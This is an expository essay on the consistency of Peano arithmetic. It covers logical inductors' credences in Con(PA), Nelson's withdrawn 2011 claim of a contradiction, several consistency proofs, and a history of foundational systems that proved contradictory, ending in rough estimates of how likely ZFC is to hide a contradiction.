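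However, the theorem only covers lists in which every system is inconsistent. In a mixed list, a logical inductor can still learn how common contradictions are. Suppose a program lists systems that have all passed a quick search, and one in ten of them has a contradiction of at most f(n) symbols, where n is the system's place in the list. Suppose also that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an infinite part of the list where the proportion is different. Then the price on day n of "system n has a contradiction of at most f(n) symbols" tends to 0.1 as n grows. Demski's original prior handles frequencies like this badly.

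This kind of figure would be useful for estimating a miss probability, but it would apply to PA only if nothing distinguished PA from the other systems in the list. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-created logical induction, argues in a comment under Yuan's post that if mathematicians have a procedure for judging statements before proving them, an efficient trader could presumably use it, and the market's prices would have to become at least as accurate. So if experts can tell from a system's axioms whether it is likely to be consistent, a logical inductor will eventually match them, but its prices would not reveal how the experts do it.

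### Programs that never halt

A search for a contradiction is a program that halts only if it finds one, so the same results can be stated in terms of halting. If an efficient method lists programs that all halt, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to "program n halts" on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the programs take. If PA instead proves that each listed program never halts, that probability approaches 0.

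The remaining case is a program that never halts, although PA cannot prove that it never halts. If ZFC is consistent, the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC is an example. For any such program and any computable function f, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the program halting within f(n) steps tends to 0, but the probability it assigns to the program ever halting does not.

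Garrabrant and colleagues cite Calude and Stay's similar conclusion in support. Their own theorem holds without the computable distribution over running times that Calude and Stay assumed, but it does not specify on which day the probability will be close to 0.

### The remaining doubt about Con(PA)

The price of every sentence settles down to a limit, which we can write as P_∞(φ). If it kept moving between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent, so they give every theorem probability 1. For sentences that are not settled by proof, Garrabrant and colleagues prove a property they call non-dogmatism:

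*If the released theorems do not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) < 1. If they do not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) > 0.*

If PA is sound, it neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), so the limiting probability of Con(PA) lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose instead that the price of "PA is inconsistent" fell towards 0. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price dropped below 50 cents, another when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on. It would buy an unlimited number of shares for at most $1 in total. PA never refutes "PA is inconsistent", so in some plausible worlds every share is worth $1. The trader's net worth in those worlds would grow without limit, which the criterion forbids.

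Unlike the trader who bets on bounded searches, this trader never collects any money if PA is consistent. It gains only in worlds that PA cannot rule out, which correspond to nonstandard models. The doubt about Con(PA) therefore comes from how the criterion values unsettled bets, not from any sign that PA might be inconsistent.

A stronger theorem gives a minimum size for this doubt. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. For each logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that:

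*If the released theorems do not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)).*

*If they do not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)).*

Garrabrant and colleagues call these the Occam bounds, because they keep the probabilities of simpler sentences further from 0 and 1. The bounds exclude very little for Con(PA), whose limiting probability could be 0.999999 or 0.000001. If the shortest program that prints the sentence has 2,000 bits, then 2^(−κ) is about 10⁻⁶⁰², and C is unknown.

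### Whether failed searches raise the probability of Con(PA)

No theorem in the paper shows that the probability of Con(PA) rises as searches fail. The criterion can't imply anything about prices over a particular finite stretch of days, because a logical inductor remains one when its prices are changed on finitely many days. One could set the price of Con(PA) to zero for the first trillion days, or lower it after every failed search in that period, and the market would still be a logical inductor.

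In the long run, a logical inductor learns to expect bounded searches for a contradiction to fail, so their failure is little evidence for Con(PA). Since Con(PA) implies B_n, conditioning on B_n approximately divides the probability of Con(PA) by the probability of B_n. If Con(PA) has probability 0.7 and B_n has probability 0.8 at some early stage, conditioning raises the probability of Con(PA) to 0.875. Once the probability of B_n has reached 0.999, conditioning only raises 0.7 to about 0.7007. The inductor is then in almost the same position as a coherent reasoner, who was certain from the start that the search would fail. Even the early rise is not guaranteed, because no theorem shows that the market reacts as conditioning would when the process releases B_n.

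Another theorem supports the same conclusion. For any sentence, the inductor's current probability gets closer and closer to the probability it expects to assign at a given later time. So if it could predict that a run of failed searches would raise its probability for Con(PA), and it was nearly certain the searches would fail, it would already have raised that probability.

### Conditioning on consistency

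One can instead condition all the probabilities of a logical inductor over PA on Con(PA). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the result is a logical inductor over PA plus Con(PA), so all the other theorems still apply to it. It assigns Con(PA) probability 1 and becomes certain of whatever follows from Con(PA) in PA. This includes the claims that the program searching for a contradiction in PA never halts, and that if PA proves a program never halts, then the program never halts.

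But this certainty comes from the decision to condition on consistency, and the criterion also allows the opposite decision. If PA is consistent, then "PA is inconsistent" is also compatible with PA, so conditioning on it also gives a logical inductor, this time over the "self-hating theory". That inductor would be certain that PA contains a contradiction, yet come to expect every bounded search for one to fail.

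After conditioning on Con(PA), the new inductor's limiting probability is 1 for Con(PA) but strictly between 0 and 1 for the consistency of PA plus Con(PA), assuming that this larger system is sound.

### Is trust in bounded searches enough?

Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, defends the view described earlier, that PA's consistency is the series of claims about particular numbers, not Con(PA). A logical inductor gives each claim in the series a limiting probability of 1, so on this view its remaining doubt about Con(PA) is not doubt about PA's consistency.

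Artemov supports this in his 2026 paper with an argument about how people use theorems. If PA is consistent and proves that every number has some checkable property, then every number has it. To apply such a theorem to the number 17, we only need to rule out one particular derivation of a contradiction. We can calculate a limit on the length of that derivation in advance, so a bounded consistency claim is enough. The same goes for any other number, and the limit is a computable function of the number, so the theorem on bounded searches covers all these cases.

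This seems right for someone who applies theorems to particular cases, but it works less well for general conclusions. A mathematician who uses Con(PA) as a premise needs the whole statement, because the bounded claims are already theorems of PA and add nothing to it. Logicians also use sentences like Con(PA) to compare the strength of systems, and Artemov agrees that they are indispensable for this.

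Con(PA) also differs from the bounded claims in when a reasoner can believe it. It is a single sentence, which a person can accept today, whereas a logical inductor reaches full confidence in all the bounded claims only in the limit. On any given day, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues gives nonzero prices to only finitely many sentences. All the others have a price of 0, including "PA has no contradiction of at most L symbols" for all but finitely many values of L. The algorithm has not yet considered these sentences, so the price of 0 reflects a lack of confidence in them rather than evidence against them.

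Artemov answers this with a procedure for proving each claim in the series, and a single PA proof verifies that the procedure works in every case. However, Gadsby (2025) reports in *Properties of Selector Proofs* that Kurahashi and Sinclaire independently found that PA cannot verify any such procedure for PA plus Con(PA), although it can for infinitely many other sound extensions of PA. A logical inductor over PA still comes to expect every bounded search for a contradiction in PA plus Con(PA) to fail as well, if that system is consistent.

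### How long the learning takes

All these theorems describe what happens eventually. They do not say how many days a logical inductor needs before its probabilities are any good, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no general answer is computable:

*No computable function gives, for every theorem φ and every ε > 0, a day after which the price of φ always stays above 1 − ε.*

Such a function would let us decide, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem, which no program can do. We would search for a proof of the sentence while also checking for a day on which its price was lower than the function allows for a theorem. If the sentence is a theorem, we eventually find the proof. If it is not, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below 1, so we eventually find such a day. Non-dogmatism therefore both keeps a logical inductor from becoming certain of Con(PA) and makes its speed of learning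 uncomputable.

This does not rule out a useful rate for one particular series, such as the bounded consistency claims about PA, but the paper does not give one. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and users cannot focus it on a chosen question. Mercier and colleagues object that the user of a limit-computable credence never knows how close it is to its final value, and this objection also applies to a logical inductor's estimate for Con(PA).

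Two works use logical induction for other purposes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as one way for a program to assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved. Earlier designs distinguish only between finding a proof within a fixed budget and not finding one. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) cites the logical induction criterion as a forerunner of its own proposal to train language models to avoid combinations of probabilities that a bettor could exploit. A model's probabilities for related statements could fit together in this way even if the model were badly wrong about how long a contradiction in PA would take to find.

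## Nelson's failed refutation of arithmetic and the grounds for trusting it

Most mathematicians regard the consistency of PA as beyond serious doubt, but around 2010 two eminent ones doubted it in public. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, suspected that someone might one day find a contradiction. Edward Nelson of Princeton announced that he had found one, then withdrew the claim within a week. Mathematicians as capable as Nelson rarely search so hard for a contradiction, and some people who followed the episode recorded how their confidence changed. Others explained why they trusted PA, mostly for reasons other than the failure of searches.

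### Two doubters

According to Chow, Voevodsky's 2010 lecture "What If Current Foundations of Mathematics Are Inconsistent?" discussed two of the standard proofs that PA is consistent, and he found neither convincing. One of his worries was that the language of PA can express properties of numbers that no program can check. If someone derived both a statement and its negation, there might be no way to find out which was true of the numbers, so some of these statements may have no definite meaning.

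Nelson distrusted induction. He accepted that every number has a next one, but not that operations such as repeated exponentiation always produce a number reachable by counting. The usual argument that they do is that the calculation must end after some number of steps. But for a tower of exponents, the only way to express that number of steps is with another such tower, so Nelson considered the argument circular. He had once suggested that 80⁵⁰⁰⁰, the number of ways to fill a typewritten page, might not exist.

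On 27 September 2011 the mathematician Baez (2011) reported in *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic* that Nelson claimed to have found a contradiction in PA, and even in a small part of primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a weak system without "for all" or "for some" that logicians widely regard as safe. The Fields medallist Terence Tao described a likely error the same day. Nelson twice defended the proof in the comments on Baez's post. Daniel Tausk independently found the same error and wrote to Nelson on 29 September. On 1 October Nelson replied to Tao, "You are quite right, and my original response was wrong."

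### Nelson's strategy

Nelson tried to adapt a proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem that Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz had published in 2010. Their proof uses the complexity of a number, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Gregory Chaitin had proved that for every consistent system T with enough arithmetic, there is a length ℓ such that T cannot prove that any particular number has complexity greater than ℓ.

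To see why, suppose a program searches through the proofs in T until it finds one showing that some number x has complexity greater than ℓ, and then prints x. The program is mainly a proof checker for T, so it is shorter than ℓ bits if ℓ is large enough. Since it prints x, the complexity of x is at most ℓ. Tracing the run gives a proof of this in T, so T is inconsistent.

Kritchman and Raz combined this theorem with the surprise examination puzzle. A teacher announces that an examination will be held next week on a day the students will not expect. It cannot be on Friday, because by Thursday evening they would expect it. With Friday excluded, it cannot be on Thursday either, and the same reasoning excludes each earlier day.

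The mathematical version concerns the numbers from 0 to 2^(ℓ+1). There are more of them than programs of at most ℓ bits, so at least one has complexity greater than ℓ. Suppose exactly one does. We can run all the short programs side by side until they have printed all the other numbers. T can then prove that the remaining number has complexity greater than ℓ, which Chaitin's theorem rules out if T is consistent. So there must be at least two such numbers. The same argument rules out exactly two, then exactly three, and so on, until there would have to be more such numbers than there are numbers on the list.

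If T could prove its own consistency, it could carry out this absurd argument itself. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Nelson wanted to run the argument without this assumption. He used a weak system made up of layers, each limiting how complicated a proof may be. Roughly speaking, as Tao explained, each layer can prove that the one before it is consistent. Nelson planned to use a new layer at every step, so that no layer would need to prove its own consistency. If this had worked, it would have shown that the weak system, and therefore PA, was inconsistent.

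### The mistake

The length ℓ must be large enough for the searching program to fit into fewer than ℓ bits. A program that searches only one layer has to specify which one, and Nelson's argument needs more than 2^ℓ layers. If ℓ is 1,000, most layer numbers take about 1,000 bits to write down, which leaves no room for the proof checker. For these layers the program is longer than ℓ bits, so the number it prints may well have complexity greater than ℓ, and no contradiction follows.

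Nelson replied that he used a single, sufficiently short proof checker for the whole system. Tao answered that the program might then find a proof that exceeds the layer's limits. In that case, a contradiction follows only if the whole system is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem the system cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

A rule that accepts every proof can be much shorter than one that accepts proofs only up to some complicated limit. The error is easy to miss because people expect part of a system to be simpler than the whole.

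Nelson went back to work the next day, and by March 2013 he believed he had repaired the argument. This time he planned to produce an explicit derivation of a contradiction that a computer could check, but he left the work unfinished. Tao and the logician Sam Buss studied the manuscripts and concluded that the later steps still seemed to assume that the system was consistent.

### What the failure was worth

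In an online discussion during the episode, one participant said their estimate of the risk of a contradiction rose when Nelson announced his proof, fell when Tao objected, rose a little when Nelson replied, and fell again when Tao answered. They thought they might have given a 99.9 per cent chance that arithmetic was consistent before the announcement. They could not tell how much of the change came from the evidence and how much from thinking harder after a shock.

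When Nelson withdrew his claim, a determined expert had searched for a contradiction for twenty-five years and failed. By the formula for updating on a failed search, this should leave confidence in arithmetic slightly higher than before. If Nelson had a 5 per cent chance of finding a contradiction if there was one, his failure would raise a credence of 99.9 per cent in arithmetic's consistency to about 99.905 per cent.

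Even 5 per cent seems too high. A reader of Baez's post pointed out that Nelson's system was vastly weaker than PA and could not even prove that exponentiation always gives a result. Nelson would have missed a contradiction that depended on PA's more complicated induction axioms. The error that Tao and Tausk found would also have existed whether or not PA was consistent, so we learn little about PA from it.

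Another participant in the online discussion rejected the common view that every interesting theorem proved without meeting a contradiction is evidence for PA. They gave no reasons, but there are some. Mathematicians usually try to prove statements they already believe, guided by their picture of the numbers. If two results conflict, they look for a mistake in one of the proofs rather than in the axioms. Most everyday proofs also use fairly simple forms of induction.

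Still, ordinary work is a reasonable test for short contradictions from familiar axioms, though a poor one for other contradictions. If familiar axioms led to a contradiction in a few pages, someone would probably have noticed. Some accepted proofs also use very strong induction. Chow's example is Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's theorem on graph minors, whose proof uses much stronger induction than Gentzen's consistency proof does.

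The same participant noted that thousands of people had worked on whether P equals NP, while far fewer had looked for a contradiction in PA. Baez welcomed the few who try, because if PA were inconsistent and everyone believed it was consistent, it would take a long time to find out.

### The axioms are true of the numbers

The simplest argument for PA's consistency is that its axioms are true of the natural numbers, so are its theorems, and true statements cannot contradict each other. Landsburg (2011) gives this argument in *Big News*, in response to Nelson's announcement. The argument does not depend on anyone's search for a contradiction.

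One of Landsburg's readers called this argument circular, partly because they thought that rules of inference preserve truth only if PA is consistent. Landsburg replied, correctly, that the rules preserve truth whatever the axioms are. The argument does not assume its own conclusion, but it does assume that every formula of arithmetic is definitely true or false of the numbers. According to Chow, this goes beyond assuming that the numbers continue without end. It covers formulas of the form "for all x there is a y such that for all z there is a w…", with any number of alternations between "for all" and "there is". Voevodsky doubted this assumption, so the argument would not have persuaded him.

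The same reader's better objection was that, before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in early set theory, someone could have argued in the same way that its axioms were true of sets and therefore consistent. Landsburg answered that almost everyone agrees we can talk about the natural numbers, while the universe of sets is much harder to grasp. When the reader pressed the point, Landsburg added that thousands of years of mathematics based on our intuitions about numbers had produced no contradiction. His defence of the truth argument therefore relied partly on a failed search for contradictions.

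### Gentzen's proof

Gentzen's 1936 proof avoids assuming that every formula is definitely true or false. Chow explains it as a game. The board holds finitely many sentences, and you win when one of them is a true numerical statement such as 2 + 2 = 4. If you point to "for some x, F(x)", you choose a number and add that case to the board. If you point to "for all x, F(x)", an opponent chooses a number and replaces the sentence with that case.

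Gentzen showed how to construct a winning strategy for every theorem of PA. The axioms have winning strategies, and each rule of inference lets us build a winning strategy for its conclusion from the strategies for its premises. Nobody can win with only 0 = 1 on the board, so 0 = 1 is not a theorem.

It remains to show that every game played with these strategies comes to an end. For this Gentzen used ordinals, which extend the natural numbers and which Chow writes as lists inside lists. The empty list stands for 0, (()) for 1 and ((),) for 2. The list ((())) is larger than all the lists that stand for natural numbers. Someone counting down from ((())) must first step down to one of those numbers. They can choose a million, but after that they can take at most a million more steps. Deeper nesting allows much longer countdowns. Gentzen needs the following principle:

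*If a program produces a strictly decreasing sequence of these ordinals, the sequence comes to an end.*

PA can prove this for lists nested to any fixed depth, but not for all depths at once. PRA is enough for the rest of the proof. Gentzen therefore replaced PA's infinitely many induction axioms, some about very complicated properties, with a single principle about finite lists.

According to Chow, Voevodsky objected that Gentzen had only called the principle self-evident, and that by Gödel's theorem the usual kinds of induction cannot prove it. Chow replies that Gentzen did give an inductive argument, and that it is ordinary by normal mathematical standards. He thinks Voevodsky's objection makes sense only if a convincing consistency proof has to use a strictly weaker system, and in that case the objection rules out all consistency proofs.

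Chow's reply seems right, but Gentzen's proof helps some people more than others. Sazonov (2004), in *Could PA be inconsistent?*, recalls someone's remark that the proof strengthened our feeling that PA is consistent by only an epsilon, an infinitesimal amount. This is about right for people who already accept the truth argument. Someone who is unsure about complicated formulas but finds the principle about countdowns obvious has much more to gain. Nelson gained nothing, because he rejected PRA as well.

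### Contradictions that would spread

Other proofs show that if PA is inconsistent, so is some other system. Gödel and Gentzen independently proved this for Heyting arithmetic, which has the axioms of PA but does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Anyone who trusts Heyting arithmetic therefore has no reason to suspect that this assumption makes PA inconsistent.

In 2015 Harvey Friedman announced a result of this kind about ordinary analysis, though he did not formally publish it. It uses a weak basic system together with a version of the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, a standard result in university courses:

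*Every bounded infinite sequence of rational numbers has an infinite subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together.*

If PA is inconsistent, so is this combination. The theorem is stronger than it looks, because one can use it to construct sets that no program can compute, such as the set of all programs that halt. Repeating the construction gives sets for all the properties in PA's induction axioms.

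These results make only a conditional claim, so they are not circular. They also add to the evidence from failed searches, because a contradiction in PA would lead to one in a small part of analysis. The long use of analysis without a contradiction therefore also counts in favour of PA. However, the translated contradiction could be much longer than the original, so this evidence may still provide only limited support.

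### Artemov's proof inside PA

Artemov's claim that PA proves its own consistency rests on the procedure described earlier, which rules out one possible derivation of 0 = 1 at a time. PA cannot define truth for all its formulas, but it can define truth for formulas up to any given complexity. The procedure uses a definition that covers the most complex formula in the derivation, and produces a proof in PA that every line is true under that definition. Since 0 = 1 is not true under it, the derivation does not end in 0 = 1.

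An obvious objection is that an inconsistent PA would prove anything, including that this procedure works. Artemov answers that an ordinary mathematical argument establishes consistency, and that the purpose of the formal proof in PA is to check that this argument uses no assumptions beyond those of PA. He also sees a benefit in checking one finite certificate instead of infinitely many derivations.

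Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the method to set theory without the axiom of choice. Grobner's procedure picks out the finitely many axioms used in a given derivation and relies on the system's own proof that those axioms are consistent. Grobner places this between checking cases one at a time and proving the single sentence Con(T), and does not regard it as a challenge to Gödel's theorem.

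Neither method helps a doubter much. Artemov's procedure can approve a derivation that uses induction for complicated formulas only by using induction for formulas at least as complicated.

One of Artemov's own examples shows the problem. It combines all the systems in an infinite sequence that starts with PA, where each later system adds an axiom that the previous one is consistent. Any derivation in the combined system uses only finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some system in the sequence. The next system has the consistency of that one as an axiom, so the derivation cannot end in 0 = 1. By Artemov's definition, the combined system proves its own consistency, but the proof merely cites the axioms that a doubter would question. His result about PA helps show what a consistency argument has to assume, but it gives little reason for confidence beyond the truth argument.

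### Chow's assessment

More than one proof supports Chow's verdict that the consistency of PA is a proven theorem. People who accept every formula of arithmetic as meaningful can rely on the truth argument, and those who don't can use Gentzen's proof or Friedman's result. Rejecting all three means also rejecting a large part of ordinary mathematics.

Chow also imagines a strict formalist called Stefan, who can check that a proof follows the rules but thinks its symbols mean nothing. Suppose a program looks for positive whole numbers a and b such that a² = 2b². Most people know it will never find any, because there is a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. Stefan can only treat this as a well-confirmed theory, much as physicists treat the claim that nothing can send information faster than light. The same is true of the consistency of PA, so for Stefan failed searches are almost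 the only evidence. He also can't explain why other mathematicians are so good at predicting how such searches will turn out. Chow suspects that few mathematicians, if any, hold this view. Even Nelson did not, because he thought one could demonstrate the consistency of some systems.

### Evidence without proof

Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, takes a less extreme view, arguing that proofs can be only part of the justification for believing that mathematics as a whole is consistent. Every consistency proof depends on some further system, so we eventually have to rely on evidence other than proof.

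Paseau thinks that arithmetic comes closer than set theory to the old ideal of self-evident axioms. He also describes Russell's view that we accept the axioms of arithmetic because they imply facts such as 1 + 2 = 3, just as we accept a law of physics because it makes correct predictions. On this view, PA has successful predictions in its favour, besides the absence of contradictions. But simple sums follow from a weak part of PA that lacks induction, so they are poor evidence for the induction axioms that the doubters question.

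The philosopher Sean Walsh has defended the idea that people can come to know PA's axioms through judgements of probability. Some critics object that suitable probabilities for arithmetic may be impossible to compute. Walsh proves in reply that a program can approximate some of them, but leaves the source of confirmation in arithmetic for later work. A coherent reasoner learns nothing from checking individual numbers, so Walsh's account must include some other source of support before we can use it to judge how much a failed search should raise confidence.

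Alan Baker objected more directly in 2007 that checking cases should not by itself increase confidence in a claim about all numbers. He reasoned that the numbers people have checked are a biased sample, because almost all of them are small and a number's size strongly affects its properties.

Paseau replies that small numbers are sometimes the hardest test. Computers have verified Goldbach's conjecture for even numbers up to about 4 × 10¹⁸. The number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes tends to increase with its size, and the evidence suggests that from 100,000 onwards there are always at least 500. A counterexample would therefore most likely be small and fall within the range already checked.

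This reply does not carry over to Con(PA). Very short proofs can establish little, so the early cases are the least likely to contain a contradiction. Paseau mentions another conjecture like this, that there are no odd perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors). Mathematicians have proved that any odd perfect number must exceed 10¹⁵⁰⁰. Baker's objection is therefore stronger against failed searches in PA than against the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture.

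Paseau's "frontloading" argument applies more widely. Let v(n) be the strength of the evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, after we have checked every number up to n. If each new case adds something, v(n) keeps increasing but can never exceed 1, so it approaches a limit. For any small amount ε, there is then a number N after which all the remaining cases together add less than ε. Almost all the evidence that checking could provide therefore comes from the numbers up to N, even though these are small compared with the numbers that follow.

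The argument is valid, but it does not establish how large N is. If the miss probability follows the slow curve described earlier, N is far beyond any search anyone could carry out. The argument also assumes that each case adds some support, which is false for a coherent reasoner. Paseau has shown that small cases can provide most of the support, but not that the cases we can check do.

### How much comes from failed searches

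Suppose someone ignored every argument for PA's consistency and started with even odds. To reach the 99.9 per cent that the participant in the online discussion mentioned, they would need a miss probability of about 0.001, meaning that past searches would have found 999 out of 1,000 possible contradictions. Nothing in the record supports that figure. Exhaustive searches cover only tiny proofs, Nelson's attempt concerned a much weaker system, and ordinary work is a poor test for unusual contradictions.

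Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that the axioms are true of the natural numbers and thinks PA has an even chance of being consistent if they are not. Their credence that PA is consistent starts at 99.5 per cent. Even if past searches had an even chance of finding any contradiction that existed, the failure of those searches raises this credence only to about 99.75 per cent. These percentages are only illustrative, but I know of no plausible values that make failed searches the main source of such high confidence for someone who accepts the truth argument.

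Failed searches also matter indirectly, because they help explain why people are so sure that the axioms are true. The early concept of a set seemed clear to many who used it, but it led to a contradiction within a few decades. People have reasoned about whole numbers for thousands of years without a similar failure. This record is better evidence for the intuitions behind PA than for the formal system, and it is weakest as evidence for induction on very complicated formulas, which people have seldom used.

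## Systems that proved contradictory and systems that have held

Early set theory turned out to be contradictory, and so did several other foundations for mathematics, including some by leading logicians. The time it took to find each contradiction gives a rough idea of how long one might go undetected in ZFC.

### Five contradictions

Gottlob Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from logic alone, and he published the first volume of his system in 1893. One of his axioms, Basic Law V, in effect guaranteed that every property has a set of exactly the things with that property. In June 1902, when Frege's second volume was already at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Frege's system implied that this set exists, but it would be a member of itself exactly when it is not, so the system was contradictory.

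The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradoxes and Contemporary Logic* describes several related paradoxes from the same period. Cesare Burali-Forti's paradox concerns the ordinals, which extend the natural numbers into the infinite. The collection of all ordinals is itself well-ordered, so it would have an ordinal larger than every ordinal. In Jules Richard's paradox, someone who lists all the definable real numbers can define one that is not on the list, by making its nth digit differ from the nth digit of the nth number listed.

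In 1932 Alonzo Church proposed a logic based on functions instead of sets. According to Rosser (1984), in *Highlights of the History of the Lambda-Calculus*, he and Stephen Kleene refuted it in 1935 with a variation of Richard's paradox. Haskell Curry published a much simpler proof in 1942. For any statement A, Church's system allows one to construct a statement Φ that is equal to "Φ implies A". Then:

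1. Φ implies Φ.
2. Φ implies (Φ implies A), because the second Φ in line 1 equals "Φ implies A".
3. Φ implies A, because using the assumption Φ twice is no different from using it once.
4. Φ, because line 3 is the statement that Φ equals.
5. A, from lines 3 and 4.

Since A can be any statement, the system proves 0 = 1. Logicians took three years to find a contradiction in Church's system and ten to find this one, even though this one is only a few lines long. Church proved in 1935 that the part of the system that deals only with functions is consistent, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lambda Calculi* notes. That part later influenced the design of programming languages.

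W. V. Quine's textbook *Mathematical Logic* (1940) added large collections, which could not be members of anything, to a set theory he had proposed three years earlier. In 1942 Rosser derived Burali-Forti's paradox from the book's axioms, one of which allowed too many collections to count as sets. Hao Wang found a repair, and Quine adopted it in the revised edition of 1951.

Per Martin-Löf's type theory of 1971 treated each statement as a type and each proof of it as an element of that type. It had a type of all types, which was an element of itself. By 1972 Jean-Yves Girard had used a version of Burali-Forti's paradox to construct an element of every type, and so a proof of every statement. Martin-Löf's manuscript had included an argument that would have implied consistency, but that argument also relied on a type of all types. Martin-Löf replaced the type of all types with a sequence of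 universes, each an element of the next. The proof assistants Rocq and Lean use a similar hierarchy.

The fifth case involves large cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Many large cardinal axioms assert that there is a function j from the universe V of all sets to a collection M. Whatever is true of a set x in V must be true of j(x) in M, and j must move at least one ordinal. *Strong Axioms of Infinity and the search for V* (Woodin, 2010) explains that requiring M to contain more sets gives stronger axioms, and that the obvious maximum is M = V. William Reinhardt proposed this maximum in 1967, and Kenneth Kunen refuted it in 1971.

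Kunen's proof starts with κ, the first ordinal that j moves. Applying j to κ repeatedly gives an increasing sequence with a limit λ, which j leaves fixed. By the axiom of choice, there is a function f that assigns an ordinal below λ to each countably infinite set of ordinals below λ, such that for every set A of λ many ordinals below λ, f takes every value below λ on the countably infinite subsets of A.

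Because j preserves truth, j(f) has the same property. Let A be the set of all j(α) with α below λ. Then j(f) takes the value κ on some countably infinite subset of A. That subset is j(t) for some set t, so κ = j(f)(j(t)) = j(f(t)). But κ cannot be a value of j, because j fixes every ordinal below κ and sends κ and all larger ordinals above κ.

Kunen's proof needs the axiom of choice, and nobody has found a contradiction in Reinhardt's axiom without it.

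| System | Proposed | Refuted | Years | Source of the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frege's logic | 1893 | 1902 | 9 | Russell's paradox |
| Church's logic | 1932 | 1935 | 3 | Richard's paradox |
| Quine's *Mathematical Logic*, first edition | 1940 | 1942 | 2 | Burali-Forti's paradox |
| ZFC with a Reinhardt cardinal | 1967 | 1971 | 4 | A theorem about infinite sets |
| Martin-Löf's type theory | 1971 | 1972 | 1 | Burali-Forti's paradox |

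### New Foundations

Quine's earlier set theory, New Foundations (1937), looked about as risky as these systems, but it turned out to be consistent. It grew out of a theory that sorts objects into levels, with individuals at level 0, sets of individuals at level 1, sets of those sets at level 2, and so on. That theory allows the statement "x is a member of y" only if y is exactly one level above x, so it cannot describe Russell's set. Anything proved about one level also holds for the levels above it, which Holmes (2026), in *Some context for the recent proof of the consistency of Quine's set*, compares to a hall of mirrors.

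Quine removed the levels and treated the copies of an object at different levels as one object. He kept only a restriction on definitions, under which a formula defines a set if its variables could be assigned levels in the old way. "x is not a member of x" fails this test, but "x = x" passes it, so New Foundations has a set of all sets.

In 1953 Ernst Specker proved that New Foundations refutes the axiom of choice. Holmes recalls that this surprised everyone concerned. Rosser published a textbook based on New Foundations the same year, though he had cautiously assumed only a weak form of choice. The usual paradoxes did not seem to work in the system, but people now worried that it might contain some other contradiction.

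Ronald Jensen proved in 1969 that a slightly weaker version of New Foundations, which allows many different objects with no members, is consistent. This version blocks the known paradoxes in the same way as New Foundations, but Holmes (2015) points out in *Quine's "New Foundations" is consistent* that New Foundations could still contain a paradox nobody had thought of. Jensen's system is compatible with the axiom of choice, which New Foundations disproves, so the small change in the axioms greatly changes what follows from them.

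In 1995 Holmes proved that New Foundations is consistent if and only if tangled type theory is. In tangled type theory, a set's members at any one lower level determine its members at all the others. The theory was so strange that Holmes stopped holding a view on whether New Foundations was consistent.

From 2010 Holmes claimed to have a consistency proof for NF, but it was very hard to read and early versions contained errors. *The consistency of NF in Lean?*, a mailing list message, reported that Thomas Forster, another specialist, thought the proof was probably correct but could not vouch for it. In 2024 Sky Wilshaw confirmed the proof by checking the difficult part in Lean.

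Wilshaw's Lean proof shows that tangled type theory has a model. The step from there to New Foundations is not yet in Lean, but Holmes describes it as a routine variant of Jensen's argument. Wilshaw (2024) explains in *New Foundations is consistent* that a reader has to trust Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs, and check that the definitions in the theorem mean what they should. The mathematical argument needs no more than ZFC, so it shows that New Foundations is consistent if ZFC is, but gives no independent support to ZFC.

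People found no contradiction in New Foundations for 87 years because it is consistent. But its history also shows that a contradiction can go unnoticed for years. Mathematicians normally use the axiom of choice freely, and anyone who had added it to New Foundations in 1937 would have had an inconsistent system without knowing it until Specker's theorem sixteen years later.

### A naive estimate for ZFC

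The five contradictions in the table took an average of 3.8 years to find. Suppose that every inconsistent system has the same constant chance per year of someone finding a contradiction in it, and that the average wait is 3.8 years. The probability that a contradiction survives for t years is then

*m = e^(−t/3.8).*

ZFC took its modern form in the 1920s, so t is about 100 and the miss probability m is about 4 × 10⁻¹². Even someone who began with a 1 per cent credence that ZFC is consistent would then put the probability that it is inconsistent at less than one in a billion.

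This estimate depends heavily on which systems one includes. Rosser mentions two lesser-known failures. Curry began developing axioms about types of functions in 1934 and found a contradiction in them in 1955. A system that Edward Cogan published in 1955 lasted until 1961. New Foundations with the axiom of choice lasted sixteen years, and Frege's own attempt to repair Basic Law V lasted about 35, until Stanisław Leśniewski refuted it in the late 1930s. With these four included, the average wait is 10.8 years and m is about 9 × 10⁻⁵, which is 25 million times higher.

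Five cases would not determine the yearly chance of discovery very precisely, even if they were a fair sample. Suppose someone starts with no idea of its size and treats a chance between 1 and 10 per cent as equally likely as one between 0.1 and 1 per cent. After taking the five cases into account, they should put the probability of a contradiction going undiscovered for a century at (19/119)⁵, or about 1 in 10,000. Most of that probability comes from the possibility that the yearly chance is low, although the five cases make this unlikely.

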